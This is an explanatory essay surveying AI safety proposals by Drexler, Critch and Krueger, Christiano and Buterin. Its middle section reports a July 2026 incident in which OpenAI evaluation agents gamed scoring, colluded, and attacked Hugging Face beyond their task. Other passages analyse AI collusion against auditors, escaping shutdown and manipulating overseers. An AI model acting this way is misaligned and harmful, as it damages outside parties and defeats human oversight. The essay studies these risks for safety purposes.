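The 2019 report says more about why services might replace a general agent than about how to use them to run a large project. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Drexler described an arrangement for long tasks that require many skills, such as building a factory or developing a drug.

In the factory example, the owners describe what they want to several generative models. These produce dozens of plans, most of which are discarded. Other models look for mistakes in the plans' costs, safety measures and legal position, and the owners consider this advice when they choose a plan. Separate systems then carry out the work in small steps, each with its own budget and deadline, while others monitor progress and suggest changes to the plan.

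Several familiar worries about AI apply differently to an open agency. A general agent might resist a change to its goals, whereas a planning model receives a new goal in its next prompt. A general agent can also hide its plans. In an open agency, one system writes the plan and another carries it out, so the plan must exist in some form outside both. People may not understand every detail, but they can reject a plan that is badly explained.

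An open agency separates roles, and Drexler says that a large, very capable model could fill any or even all of them. This is an important change of emphasis from CAIS, where he imagined specialised systems providing specialised services. CAIS also describes a whole technology and how it grows, while an open agency is a way to organise one consequential undertaking. Unlike Dalrymple, Drexler doesn't require a formal world model or a proof. His approach can start with ordinary documents and existing AI models, but its safety depends on critics and auditors noticing problems, and they may miss some that a proof would have caught.

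One reader of the proposal doubted that an agency with people involved at several points could react fast enough to stop a hostile AI. The reader also thought the parts would compete for larger budgets even if each was mostly trustworthy, and asked what the scheme offered beyond giving an organisation AI tools. A defender replied that machines could do most of the checking, using perhaps 10 to 20 times as much computing for each answer. A company might well accept that to avoid an error that could bankrupt it. For everyday work a single agent would be much cheaper, and Drexler himself sees no problem with using one for narrow tasks such as driving. The pressure Gwern describes would therefore be weakest where mistakes are visibly expensive.

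Drexler has since fitted these ideas into a larger argument in *AI Prospects*, an online series of essays. After two years and 27 articles, he summed up the argument in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. He had Anthropic's model Claude identify and summarise the main ideas, then edited the result. He begins by calling intelligence "a resource, not an entity". It gives people implementation capacity, the ability to design, build and deploy complex systems on a large scale.

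The essay also restates why Drexler expects capable AI to remain steerable. Evolution shaped animals above all to survive, while developers select AI models for how well they perform tasks, so a model may reason very well about self-preservation without having it as a basic drive. Drexler agrees that a system persistently pursuing an unbounded goal would try to preserve itself and gather resources, but he thinks such goals result from how people design and use AI, not from intelligence itself.

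### Could the reviewers conspire?

An open agency gives people little protection if its planners, critics and auditors collude against them. Drexler thinks such collusion would be fragile. Many writers have dismissed the idea of using AIs to check one another because they assumed that very intelligent systems would find a way to cooperate against humans.

Drexler says a group can collude more easily when it is small, its members are alike, and the plot can succeed even if some of them stay out of it. It also helps if they deal with each other repeatedly, can see what the others do, and all know that these conditions hold. Designers can reverse each condition by using many systems with different training and opposed tasks, giving them single decisions without any memory of earlier ones, and telling each only what it needs to know. He points out that much of this is good practice anyway, because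 varied proposals and critics also produce better answers.

The argument's strength depends on how independent the systems are. For example, a plot to approve a dangerous plan might need all five reviewers, each of whom has a probability of 0.2 of joining. If they decide independently, the plot succeeds with probability 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or 0.00032. If they are copies that always decide alike, four of them add no protection and the probability is 0.2, which is 625 times as high.

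Real systems will fall somewhere between the two. Let *c* be the probability that something they have in common, such as a flaw in their training, makes all the reviewers decide as one. Otherwise they decide independently. With *n* reviewers who would each join with probability *p*, the chance that all of them do is

*cp* + (1 − *c*)*p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *c* at only 0.1, the probability that all five reviewers join is about 0.02, more than sixty times the figure for full independence. Doubling the number of reviewers to ten hardly lowers it, since the first term stays at 0.02. A designer would gain much more by finding reviewers who fail for different reasons. If the plot needs only three of the five, the probability that enough reviewers join is almost 0.06 even when they are fully independent.

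Drexler considers the worst case, in which each system infers that others like it must exist and reasons that it should cooperate with them. He argues that systems this clever would also infer that some of the others are unlike them and have been assigned to catch them, so they would see that colluding was risky. When he said that only something like a theorem could justify dismissing the whole approach, a critic answered that nobody should expect such a theorem, because some possible groups of twenty superintelligences would betray each other and some would not. Dalrymple, who relies on a version of Drexler's argument, still expects two superintelligent systems in an unconstrained contest to end up colluding.

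In January 2025 Drexler returned to the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He asked what would make collusion a losing strategy for even the most self-interested superintelligent AI, and gave much the same conditions as before. Neither version includes an experiment, but events at OpenAI in July 2026 came close to one, though nobody had planned them as a test of Drexler's ideas.

### The attack on Hugging Face

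OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to measure how well its models could do hacking exercises. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but some, mostly those whose exercises were impossible by mistake, found a way to communicate and looked for ways to cheat the automated scoring. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

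METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the others cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. More than 90% of those who had been in contact with the group for at least four hours beforehand quickly took part. Some risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the rest.

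Nearly all the conditions that Drexler recommends were missing:

| Condition meant to prevent collusion | What happened in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Many actors | Present: about 1,200 agents communicated |
| One defector can spoil the plot | Absent: the attack needed only some of the agents |
| Different histories and opposed aims | Largely absent: one internal OpenAI model was the main one involved, and the agents shared an interest in cheating |
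| Single decisions that others cannot see | Absent: agents exchanged messages and results for days |
| Little common knowledge | Absent: newcomers could read what the others were planning |

The only condition present was a large number of agents, which gave no protection and probably helped them, because they could divide the work among themselves. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. It had in effect set up an agency with planners and workers but no auditor who answered to anyone outside. *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the version of the report on LessWrong, describes an agent that judged the attack malicious and refused to take part. The attack continued without it. A single refusal would have mattered only if the attack had required that agent's consent or the agent had been able to alert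 someone who could stop it.

Drexler's defenders can fairly say that the incident does not refute his argument, which is about systems that answer questions and are deliberately kept apart and set against each other. OpenAI's agents could act, and nobody had given any of them the job of exposing the others.

But OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents. Drexler begins his argument by explicitly assuming that people can control what information reaches the systems, and in July 2026 that assumption failed. The conditions he lists are barriers that people have to maintain while capable systems look for gaps in them. Once the agents found a gap, several conditions failed together, because the same channel let them see each other's actions, share what they knew and act repeatedly as a group.

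The incident also counts against a simple version of the argument from bounded tasks. Each agent had a narrow exercise, yet hundreds of them went after resources that nobody had given them. Drexler assumes that developers penalize a system for wasted effort and for going beyond its task. An agent whose main goal is to pass has no such reason to stop, especially if it cannot pass honestly. A deadline or budget in the instructions is therefore a much weaker limit than one that the surrounding system enforces.

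The exact percentages may be off, but the scale of the cooperation is not in much doubt. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could redact non-public information, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from what the report notes. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to review, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

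### The forecast in 2025 and 2026

Drexler's prediction that machines would take over AI research task by task has held up well. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the second estimate, and neither figure measures how much Claude has sped up research.

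OpenAI announced in the same month that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Drexler described a similar division in 2019, in which humans gradually leave the research loop but continue to guide it from outside.

Drexler was less successful in predicting what kind of system would provide the services. In a July 2023 review of his forecast, he said he had expected specialised systems, but large language models had shown how one general technology could provide many different services. He conceded that this weakened his claim that a general agent would be harder to build than a set of services. General agents now seemed more directly within reach than he had expected, and he thought people would probably develop them even though services had made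 them less valuable.

Since then, AI companies have begun to sell general models as agents that can work for hours on one assignment. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler argues that this supports his view, because "agentic" products organise work on particular tasks and do not pursue goals of their own, and because the leading systems increasingly combine several components. Most of these products do fit his definition of a service, even though the models are capable of much more than the task they are given, as long as somebody sets the assignment and it ends.

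This defence makes the forecast harder to test, because if every agent with an assignment counts as a service, the spread of agents can never be evidence against CAIS. A better test is what people allow the agents to do. An agent that fixes one fault in a program and then stops is a service, however long the job takes. One that has a standing instruction to increase a firm's profits, controls its own budget and hires other agents as it sees fit is close to what Drexler said nobody would need. *How and why to read Drexler on AI* lists when people might still want such agents as one of the questions his recent work leaves largely unexplored.

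## Delegation among many people and many AI systems

Dalrymple and Drexler each describe a way to get useful work out of powerful AI safely. ARCHES instead lists problems that must be solved for many people to live alongside many powerful AI systems, and suggests technical research that might help. Critch and Krueger don't try to show that a catastrophe is likely. They write almost entirely about human extinction because hardly anyone wants it, even though people disagree about what a good future would be.

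### AI that humanity could not stop

Critch and Krueger call an AI system or technology prepotent if deploying it would transform humanity's habitat, currently the Earth, at least as significantly as everything humanity has done to it so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Humanity must also be unable to stop or reverse the change, even if every living person agreed to try. Redirecting the change does not count as stopping it.

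Prepotence is defined by a system's effects, whereas superintelligence and general intelligence are defined by its abilities. Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including science and social skills. A prepotent system might be neither superintelligent nor generally intelligent. A virus can kill a far more intelligent animal by multiplying faster than the immune system can respond, and machines that copied themselves and used up resources fast enough could overwhelm civilisation in a similar way. A system might also be prepotent if it could do science and engineering better than all the world's experts together, or persuade nations to hand over control of their resources.

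In ARCHES, an "AI system" means any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not they cooperate or were built by the same people. An economy of machine-run firms could therefore be prepotent even if no single program in it was especially clever. A system can also become prepotent after its release, for example by acquiring a new skill.

A prepotent AI is a "misaligned prepotent AI" (MPAI) if deploying it would create conditions that the human species could not survive. An unstoppable system that kept people alive but miserable would not be an MPAI. Critch and Krueger set the threshold there because it is much easier to agree on what would be a disaster than to say what alignment with all of humanity would mean.

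ARCHES argues that prepotent AI would be deadly unless people worked hard to make it safe. Humans need breathable air, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines already operate under the ocean and on Mars. Most ways of transforming a planet would violate at least one of these human needs. But developers do not choose a transformation at random, so the argument shows that safety takes effort without showing how much. ARCHES cites evidence on both sides of that question. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that complex, tightly connected systems should be expected to fail, yet air traffic control and some nuclear-powered aircraft carriers have excellent safety records. ARCHES also questions why anyone should take the risk, since AI that humans can stop could bring great benefits.

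### What delegation requires

Critch and Krueger use the term "delegation" rather than "alignment" because it is unclear what it would mean for a system to be aligned with several people who disagree. "Delegation" also keeps attention on the humans, who remain responsible for what they hand over.

Successful delegation depends on three human abilities. Comprehension is the ability to understand how a system works and what it will do. Instruction is the ability to convey to it what it should do. Control is the ability to keep or regain command of the situation when comprehension and instruction fail. A chief executive who delegates work has to know what her employee can do, explain what she wants, and be able to revoke his access to the building if he starts to behave erratically.

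Designers have to treat shutting down an AI system separately from other instructions because it overrides all of them. People may also lose the option to shut a system down. For instance, if an AI system runs a country's food distribution, turning it off may be politically impossible even when everybody knows it is malfunctioning.

The difficulty of all three depends on how many people and systems are involved. In the simplest case, one person delegates to one system, for example when someone has an AI assistant manage her savings. The "person" can also be a company or a government, if it is united enough to act as one.

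One person or institution may also delegate to many systems. For example, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 all worked for the same company. Even shutting down such a group takes care. If a command stops the systems that direct air traffic but doesn't reach the ones that fly the planes, an ordinary take-off becomes extremely dangerous.

When many people delegate to one system, they have to decide whose wishes it follows. A couple who share a household robot have this problem, and so would several countries that jointly ran a powerful AI.

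In the last case, many people delegate to many systems. Self-driving cars are an example, since no single owner can give instructions to all the cars on the road. Each car has to protect its passenger well enough to keep them as a customer, respect the people in other cars, and avoid combining with the rest of the traffic to cause a jam.

### Why one-to-one success may not be enough

Much of the technical research on catastrophic AI risk before 2020 dealt with one AI system serving one person. Critch and Krueger agree that this case comes first, because more complicated arrangements are unlikely to work if it fails. But they expect that an arrangement between one person and one powerful system would not last long.

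Outsiders would want a share of control over the system because so much would depend on it. Its creators might disagree about how to use it, especially if they had never expected to succeed and had made no plans. They could also earn money by selling copies, and other research groups would try to build the same thing. ARCHES calls this expectation the multiplicity thesis. The thesis is a claim about incentives, and those incentives might not prevail, because a project with a decisive strategic advantage could prevent everyone else from copying its system.

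Where the thesis does hold, progress on the one-to-one case can make the world more dangerous. A method that makes an AI obey its owner helps researchers who study the harder cases, but it also gives many companies the confidence to deploy such AIs, perhaps before anybody understands how they will affect one another. The American stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 resulted from competing traders' use of automated trading systems. If algorithms come to act in many more areas of life, their interactions could do much greater damage.

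Critch and Krueger question whether people with reliable AI could coordinate its use by ordinary political means. They imagine that half of all humans can suddenly think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might flourish, or pollution and attempts to seize power might outpace every institution meant to restrain them. An optimist could cite the Montreal Protocol, which banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Governments signed it in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem, but for the faster half of humanity those years would be like 14,000.

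ARCHES does not claim to know which outcome is more likely. It concludes only that it would be wise to study delegation among many people and many systems before the world urgently needs the answers. It leaves open how researchers should divide their time between the simple case and the complicated ones.

### Nine types of risk

Critch and Krueger sort the ways AI could cause extinction into nine types. Types 1a to 1e are deployments of MPAI, classified by what its developers knew and intended. Types 2a to 2d are social conditions that make those deployments more likely.

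| Type | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| 1a. Uncoordinated development | No single team is responsible for the dangerous technology |
| 1b. Unrecognised prepotence | The developers fail to see that humanity will be unable to stop it |
| 1c. Unrecognised misalignment | The developers fail to see that people cannot survive it |
| 1d. Involuntary deployment | A known danger gets out through accident, theft or the system's own actions |
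| 1e. Voluntary deployment | The developers allow it out of indifference, malice or confusion |
| 2a. Unsafe development races | Competitors neglect safety to get ahead |
| 2b. Economic displacement of humans | Machines do most of the producing and trading, and people lose their bargaining power |
| 2c. Human enfeeblement | People become physically or mentally weaker through relying on AI |
| 2d. Impaired discussion | Alarmism, party politics, secrecy or an air of science fiction prevents sensible debate about extinction risk |

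Only type 1e requires anyone to release a system they know to be deadly. Type 1a can happen even if no team is reckless. Suppose one group runs a powerful AI that manages machine-learning projects but lacks a key ability, and another group publishes an algorithm that supplies it. The AI could then find and use the algorithm and become prepotent, even if each group's own work had passed a safety review.

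Economic displacement could lead to the same result more slowly. Companies without human staff might appear first in finance or supply management, then in mining and forestry. If some of these companies could together sustain and expand an economy on their own, people would have nothing left to trade for influence over it. The machine economy would then be prepotent even though nobody had decided to build it, and its waste and resource use could make the Earth uninhabitable.

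### Research on sharing control

Of the 29 research directions in ARCHES, those that involve several stakeholders are the most relevant to a multipolar world. Critch and Krueger hope that rivals who can share control of one system will feel less pressure to race to build separate ones. They also expect a committee to be less willing than a single institution to take risks that only one member wants to take.

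One research direction is privacy for the committee that oversees an AI. A member who suspects that the system is misaligned may hesitate to propose a shutdown if the system could find out and make itself harder to shut down. Cryptography and secure rooms are the obvious protection. ARCHES points out that the committee can also influence how its adversary is designed, which spies and generals cannot do. Researchers have developed methods to prevent a program from discriminating by race or sex, and similar methods might train an AI to ignore the committee's private discussions even if it saw them.

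But nobody would notice the leaks, so a malfunction that removed this restraint would leave the AI with a large store of secrets. Another research direction in ARCHES conflicts with this one. To fill in the gaps in a committee's instructions, an AI may need a good model of how its members deliberate, and that model would also help it manipulate them. ARCHES acknowledges the conflict but doesn't resolve it.

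Shareable execution control, a research direction in ARCHES, would give every stakeholder some power over whether a system runs. The simplest version is a computer that starts only when several people have entered their passwords. Critch and Krueger mention two possible rules for shutdown, one requiring all stakeholders to agree and the other letting any one of them stop the system.

Suppose five institutions share control of an AI system. Each recognises a real danger with probability 0.9 and raises a false alarm on 1% of days, all independently. If all five must agree to shut the system down, they stop a dangerous system only 59% of the time (0.9<sup>5</sup>). If any one of them can shut it down, they almost never miss a danger, but false alarms interrupt the system on about 5% of days, or 18 days a year. A majority rule looks far better than either, since the institutions would catch more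 than 99% of dangers and shut the system down by mistake about once in 100,000 days.

But a majority rule protects the institutions only from dangers that most of them recognise and want to avoid. If three of the five would profit from a risk that falls on the other two, the two cannot block it. A veto would protect them, but it would also let any member, or anyone who stole its password, threaten a shutdown. Critch and Krueger see this danger as a reason to avoid building systems whose sudden shutdown would cause widespread harm.

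Even if many people share control of one AI system, other groups will own systems of their own. The research direction called capacity oversight criteria would therefore determine how much computing power, data and communication bandwidth a group needs to build prepotent AI. Governments could then require groups above a threshold to register and accept audits, much as certain rules apply to American farms only above a given size. Researchers could start by measuring how much extra computing power one player needs to dominate another in a game, then work towards a theory that predicts dominance without running the contest. ARCHES notes that such experiments might produce dominating systems, that malicious groups would learn from the results what to acquire, and that many developers would settle just below any published limit.

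ARCHES comes closest to an institutional design when it discusses "existential safety systems", combinations of people and machines whose main job is to protect humanity from extinction. They might monitor factories around the world, warn of coming conflicts or order dangerous AIs to shut down. They resemble the guardian that other writers have proposed, although most of the example systems would only warn human authorities. Critch and Krueger say that such a system could misuse its power and that many countries would demand a part in governing it. They do not say who should build it or how those countries should divide control, though any plan for a multipolar world would have to specify both.

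### A shared machine that settles bets

ARCHES includes a research direction on plans that people can accept while they continue to disagree, because real governments and companies do not start from the same beliefs. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that two ideal reasoners who do start from the same beliefs can agree within a margin of ε by exchanging 1/ε<sup>2</sup> bits of information, or only 100 bits for a margin of 0.1.

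Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what policy a machine must follow when two parties own it jointly. He assumed they would want a Pareto-optimal policy, one that can't be made better for one party without making it worse for the other. A familiar approach, based on work by the economist John Harsanyi, is to give each party's wishes a fixed weight and have the machine maximise the weighted total. This works if the parties have the same beliefs, but if their beliefs differ, it can leave both expecting a worse outcome than another policy would give them.

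In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 27 (0.9 × 30). Both prefer the second policy, but no machine that gives fixed weights to Alice's and Bob's preferences can match it.

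The second policy is a bet, and Critch proved that every Pareto-optimal policy has to settle bets of this kind. It must judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs. It must also multiply each party's weight by the probability that party had given to what the machine then observes. If A and B have weights *w*<sub>A</sub> and *w*<sub>B</sub>, and gave an event the probabilities *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub>, then A's share of the total weight after the event is

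*w*<sub>A</sub>*p*<sub>A</sub> / (*w*<sub>A</sub>*p*<sub>A</sub> + *w*<sub>B</sub>*p*<sub>B</sub>).

Suppose the weights start at 0.5 each, and the machine observes an event to which A gave a probability of 0.9 and B gave 0.3. The products are 0.45 and 0.15, so A's weight rises to 0.75 and B's falls to 0.25. If the event had not occurred, the products would have been 0.05 and 0.35, leaving A with 0.125 and B with 0.875. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which statisticians use to revise beliefs from evidence, but here it changes how much each party's wishes count.

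Both parties have reason to sign this agreement, though each thinks the other is making a mistake by signing. Using its own probabilities, A expects to end up with an average weight of 0.6875 (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.125). B, using its own, expects the same weight for itself (0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.875).

A Pareto optimal bargain can still be unfair. Critch points out that a machine that serves only one party is Pareto optimal, so the result doesn't determine what the starting weights should be. The parties have to negotiate the weights, and each will compare the offer with what it could get without a deal. They may also lie about their beliefs or exaggerate how good their alternatives are.

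Even equal starting weights can lead to very unequal control. If A is right three times in a row at the same odds, the weights become about 0.96 and 0.04, and the machine serves A almost exclusively. The better forecaster gains the advantage, and in practice that may be the party that already has more data and better AI. B could insist on a minimum weight of, say, 0.2. By the theorem, the parties would then have to give up some bets that both wanted, but the loser would have less reason to abandon or sabotage the agreement.

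The result also assumes that each party knows the other's beliefs and has already learned what it can from them. When one party has private information, its confidence is evidence that the other should use to revise its own beliefs before betting. Critch lists the trading of such information as an open problem.

### Failure without a culprit

In November 2020 Critch published a post on which areas of AI research matter for human survival. He stressed work on many agents and many stakeholders but did not describe concretely how extinction might happen. He described several ways it might in March 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

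In the Production Web story, companies adopt software that helps managers make decisions and soon does most of the managing. Firms that refuse fall behind. The most automated firms trade mainly with each other, because they negotiate faster than people can, and they give generous retirement packages to the staff they replace. Regulators lose track of them. Goods are so cheap that nobody can prove harm in court, since competition cases depend mainly on whether consumers benefit. By the time people realise that the firms are not working for humanity's long-term good, everyone depends on them. The firms then gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

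Critch's post retells the story with changes, but the ending is always the same. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed, and countries with strict regulations loosen them to keep up with countries that have lax ones. He calls such a process robust because it continues when something disturbs it, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't depend on who carries out which step. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant. Anyone can lead, and if one person wanders off, the others continue and the straggler catches up. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the concept and comments under the name tkgilbert, adds that in these cases, roles such as producer and consumer explain more than the choices of particular firms do.

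Another story, Flash War, involves only two countries. Each builds an AI system that watches the other's weapons and threatens total retaliation against any attack. One system malfunctions and reports an attack that is not happening, and the resulting war kills everyone. It makes little difference whether machines launch the weapons or humans launch them on the machines' advice. Better sensors would make the accident less likely, but the danger also comes from each side's reliance on threats.

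Critch therefore recommends two kinds of remedy and thinks both may be necessary. Developers can give each AI system a strong preference against harming or sidelining people. Governments and companies can reduce competitive pressure and deal with each other in ways that reward cooperation. One sympathetic reader objected that the stories assume firms always adopt the most efficient method, when large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may rebel. This weakens the claim that the process is robust, although the stories require only that enough firms automate to put pressure on the rest.

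Two publications from 2025 develop these ideas. One is *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Krueger wrote with Nora Ammann, now director of the Safeguarded AI programme, and others. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, institutions can become less responsive to human wishes without any AI seizing power. Losses of human influence in one area also make it harder to correct losses in another, for example when companies use their wealth to influence laws.

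*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, distinguishes three kinds of failure among AI systems. In miscoordination, systems with compatible goals still fail to work together. In conflict, their goals differ and they fail to reach a settlement. In collusion, they cooperate when people need them to compete or to check each other. Collusion complicates Critch's remedy, because an AI that is good at reaching agreements could help rival companies avoid a race but might also collude with the auditors that Drexler relies on to expose it.

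### Would aligned AIs look after their owners?

Christiano, who had doubted that a single firm could seize the world's resources and keep them, also doubted the Production Web scenario. He thought the machines in it were misaligned with their owners, which is the problem that ordinary alignment research tries to solve. He argued that a firm whose AIs worked for its shareholders could automate, trade and grow as fast as its rivals, then hand over the proceeds. If food or oxygen ran short, its AIs would work as hard to secure them as they did to build factories, and an automated chief executive that saw disaster coming would tell the board.

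Critch replied that the board would have stopped listening. In his scenario, the automated executive at first meets regularly with its directors, who correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors cancel more and more of them, even though the executive warns that its decisions will fit their wishes less well. Every board would prefer that all companies slow down together, but none manages to arrange it, and competition law may be an obstacle. Critch also treats alignment as a matter of degree. A system that is 99.99% reliable is still almost certain to fail eventually, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

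Christiano disagreed. He considered a system that keeps its owners content from day to day while drifting away from what they want to be a standard example of misalignment. He also thought that caring about people would be only a small competitive disadvantage. He estimated that if everyone else reinvested 99% of their income and you reinvested 95%, your share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew ten-thousandfold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the saving rate, the loss is closer to a third, which strengthens his point.) Another participant added that a handful of governments could force a slowdown, and that honest AI advisers would tell the leaders of those governments that they were about to die.

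Critch feared that firms interested only in growth would spread because others would invest in them or copy them. Christiano asked what would make such firms better than others at gaining influence, and why, for instance, Chinese and American manufacturers would cooperate more readily than their governments do. Critch suggested that automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less, but he did not develop the argument.

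Christiano's argument is stronger for the story as written, because the story never quite explains how companies full of faithful AIs stop benefiting their owners. Critch's point applies better to situations like Flash War, where each side's AI can follow its leaders' orders and the orders themselves are dangerous. Honest advice would help there only if the advisers were competent and the leaders could stop in time.

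Their practical disagreement is narrow and mostly concerns where extra work would help most. Critch wanted existing alignment researchers to carry on, and he agreed that failing to cooperate on alignment is the central problem. But he expected companies to pay for alignment anyway, because they want their products to work, so he thought a newcomer could do more good by studying how companies and countries might bargain. Christiano thought extra work would still help most in alignment. Critch estimated at least a 10% chance this century that competing cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out, compared with at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power.

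Neither of them says much about people who own no AI and no shares. An AI that faithfully serves its owner won't necessarily protect anyone else, so these people's protection has to come from an agreement that the owners will keep.

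## Technology that favours the defender

Buterin wants to protect people with technology that makes them harder to attack, so that their safety depends less on whether the powerful keep their agreements. He set out the idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and revised it about a year later in *d/acc* (2025), after critics argued that AI might arrive too soon for the idea to work.

The "d" in d/acc can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or "differential", which means choosing which technologies to speed up. Buterin took that last idea from effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, whose members call it differential technology development. He added the condition that the defences should not give more power to a central authority.

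### Mountains and castles

Buterin uses examples from geography to connect defence with decentralisation. Switzerland leaves much power to its cantons and decides major questions by referendum, and he thinks it could survive this way partly because its mountains are hard to invade. The people of Zomia, a highland region of Southeast Asia, kept their independence for similar reasons. The open steppes of Eurasia favoured attackers, and he calls them the exact opposite of a utopia of government.

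He argues that a small community can survive without a powerful protector if defence is easy. If attack is easy, he expects either a catastrophe or a war of all against all, which ends with the strongest party in power or with a protector who stays in charge permanently.

A few hand-picked landscapes are weak evidence for a general rule about politics. Defensive technology can also protect the wrong people. A castle, for example, made the lord who owned it harder to remove. Buterin says he wants Swiss-style rather than feudal defence, so it matters who owns a defensive technology as well as what it does.

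### Four kinds of defence

Vitalik Buterin divides defence into four domains. Physical defence protects bodies and infrastructure, and biological defence protects against disease. Cyber defence covers attacks on computers in which reasonable people easily agree who the attacker is, as when somebody empties a stranger's bank account. Information defence covers cases where they may disagree about this, such as misleading news.

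For physical defence, Buterin stresses ways of living that don't rely on long supply chains, because he expects broken supply chains to kill more people in a nuclear war than the blast and initial radiation. Rooftop solar panels with batteries are one example, and they are of little use for attacking anyone. An attacker can black out a city by destroying one power station, but would have to hit thousands of roofs if the city ran on its own panels.

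Air filters remove germs whether or not anyone has identified them. An attacker can design a virus that existing vaccines don't stop, but it still has to travel through the air. Filters also reduce the need for compulsion. In a story Buterin sets in 2042, 60% of people follow advice to wear a mask when a pocket air tester detects the virus and to stay at home if they are infected. This is enough to stop a disease that might have been five times worse than Covid, because filtered air has already slowed its spread.

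Buterin's cybersecurity examples include the security chip in many phones, which works like a small, separate computer and can stay safe even if the rest of the phone is hacked. It runs much less code, so an attacker has fewer mistakes to exploit, and owning one does not help anyone break into another person's phone. He also cites his own industry, cryptocurrency. Anyone able to hack the right digital wallets could anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars, yet most of that money has not been stolen in over a decade.

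His favourite information defence is Community Notes, the system on Twitter (now X) in which users add corrections to other people's posts. Its algorithm favours notes that people across the political spectrum approve, rather than those with the most votes. A propagandist can use a thousand fake accounts on one side to make a claim look popular, but winning approval from people who usually disagree with one another is harder for propaganda than for an honest correction.

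### Removing one part at a time

To explain what each part of d/acc contributes, Buterin's 2025 essay removes them in turn.

Without its focus on defence, defensive acceleration would mean spreading powerful technology as widely and quickly as possible. This might prevent one group from becoming a global dictatorship. But if the technology favours attack, the world faces a constant risk of catastrophe or of a self-appointed protector, and people have no way to counter AI systems that become more powerful than all of them.

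Without decentralisation and democracy, a central authority would be responsible for safety. Buterin mentions a published scenario in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that uploads video and audio for machines to check. He objects that a central authority is often itself the source of danger. He cites Covid, where research funded by major governments may have started the pandemic and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.

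Without acceleration, people would try to stay safe by slowing technology down. Buterin worries that this would lose the benefits of new technology and let whoever cheats on the slowdown get ahead. He accepts that restraint sometimes works, as it has so far in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, but he doesn't expect it to work forever.

These comparisons also distinguish d/acc from two similar movements. One is effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that wants to speed up technological progress in general. Buterin shares its impatience with slow drug approvals, but he disagrees with it about AI and about its enthusiasm for military technology, which seems to him to assume that the leading military power will always be on the right side. He describes d/acc as a more selective branch of e/acc.

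Making a tool open source does not make it defensive. Buterin often agrees with open-source advocates, who want anyone to be able to inspect, use and change software, and his disease research fund, Balvi, requires its projects to be open source. But he complains that some enthusiasts for "decentralised AI" pay too little attention to defence, and one group that calls itself d/acc describes its focus as "OFFENSE".

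### One superintelligence, or many

Buterin admits that these defences alone do not settle what to do about superintelligence. He doubts both of the usual answers.

The first is a single international body, such as the proposed multinational AGI consortium known as MAGIC. Buterin thinks such a body could easily become a minimal world government if it built a superintelligence. He concedes in a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that it would reduce racing and make it easier to switch off a dangerous system. But few people would trust it. In nine social media polls, he asked his followers whether they would rather let one organisation monopolise advanced AI for ten years or delay it for everybody by ten years. The majority chose delay in every poll, and by at least two to one in seven of them.

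The polls are weak evidence of public opinion. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, points out that Buterin's followers tend to be interested in alternatives to state-run currency, so one would expect them to dislike central control. Buterin's better argument, made in the interview, is that people who might accept their own government as ruler of the world would feel differently about a major government picked at random.

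The other answer is a multipolar world, which Buterin calls polytheistic AI, where every country, and perhaps every company and person, has its own system. He thinks any political theory based on human history would prefer this to a single ruler, but he doubts the balance would last. The AIs would keep their relative power if they all grew exponentially at the same rate, but if more capable systems grew faster, a small lead would become a large one.

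Suppose one AI starts with a capability of 1 and its rival with 1.2, and each system's percentage growth rate is proportional to its current capability. When the first reaches 2, the rival is at 3, and when the first reaches 5, the rival is at 30. The rival started 20% ahead and is now six times as capable, although neither side made a special breakthrough. A sudden discovery that only the rival made would widen the gap faster.

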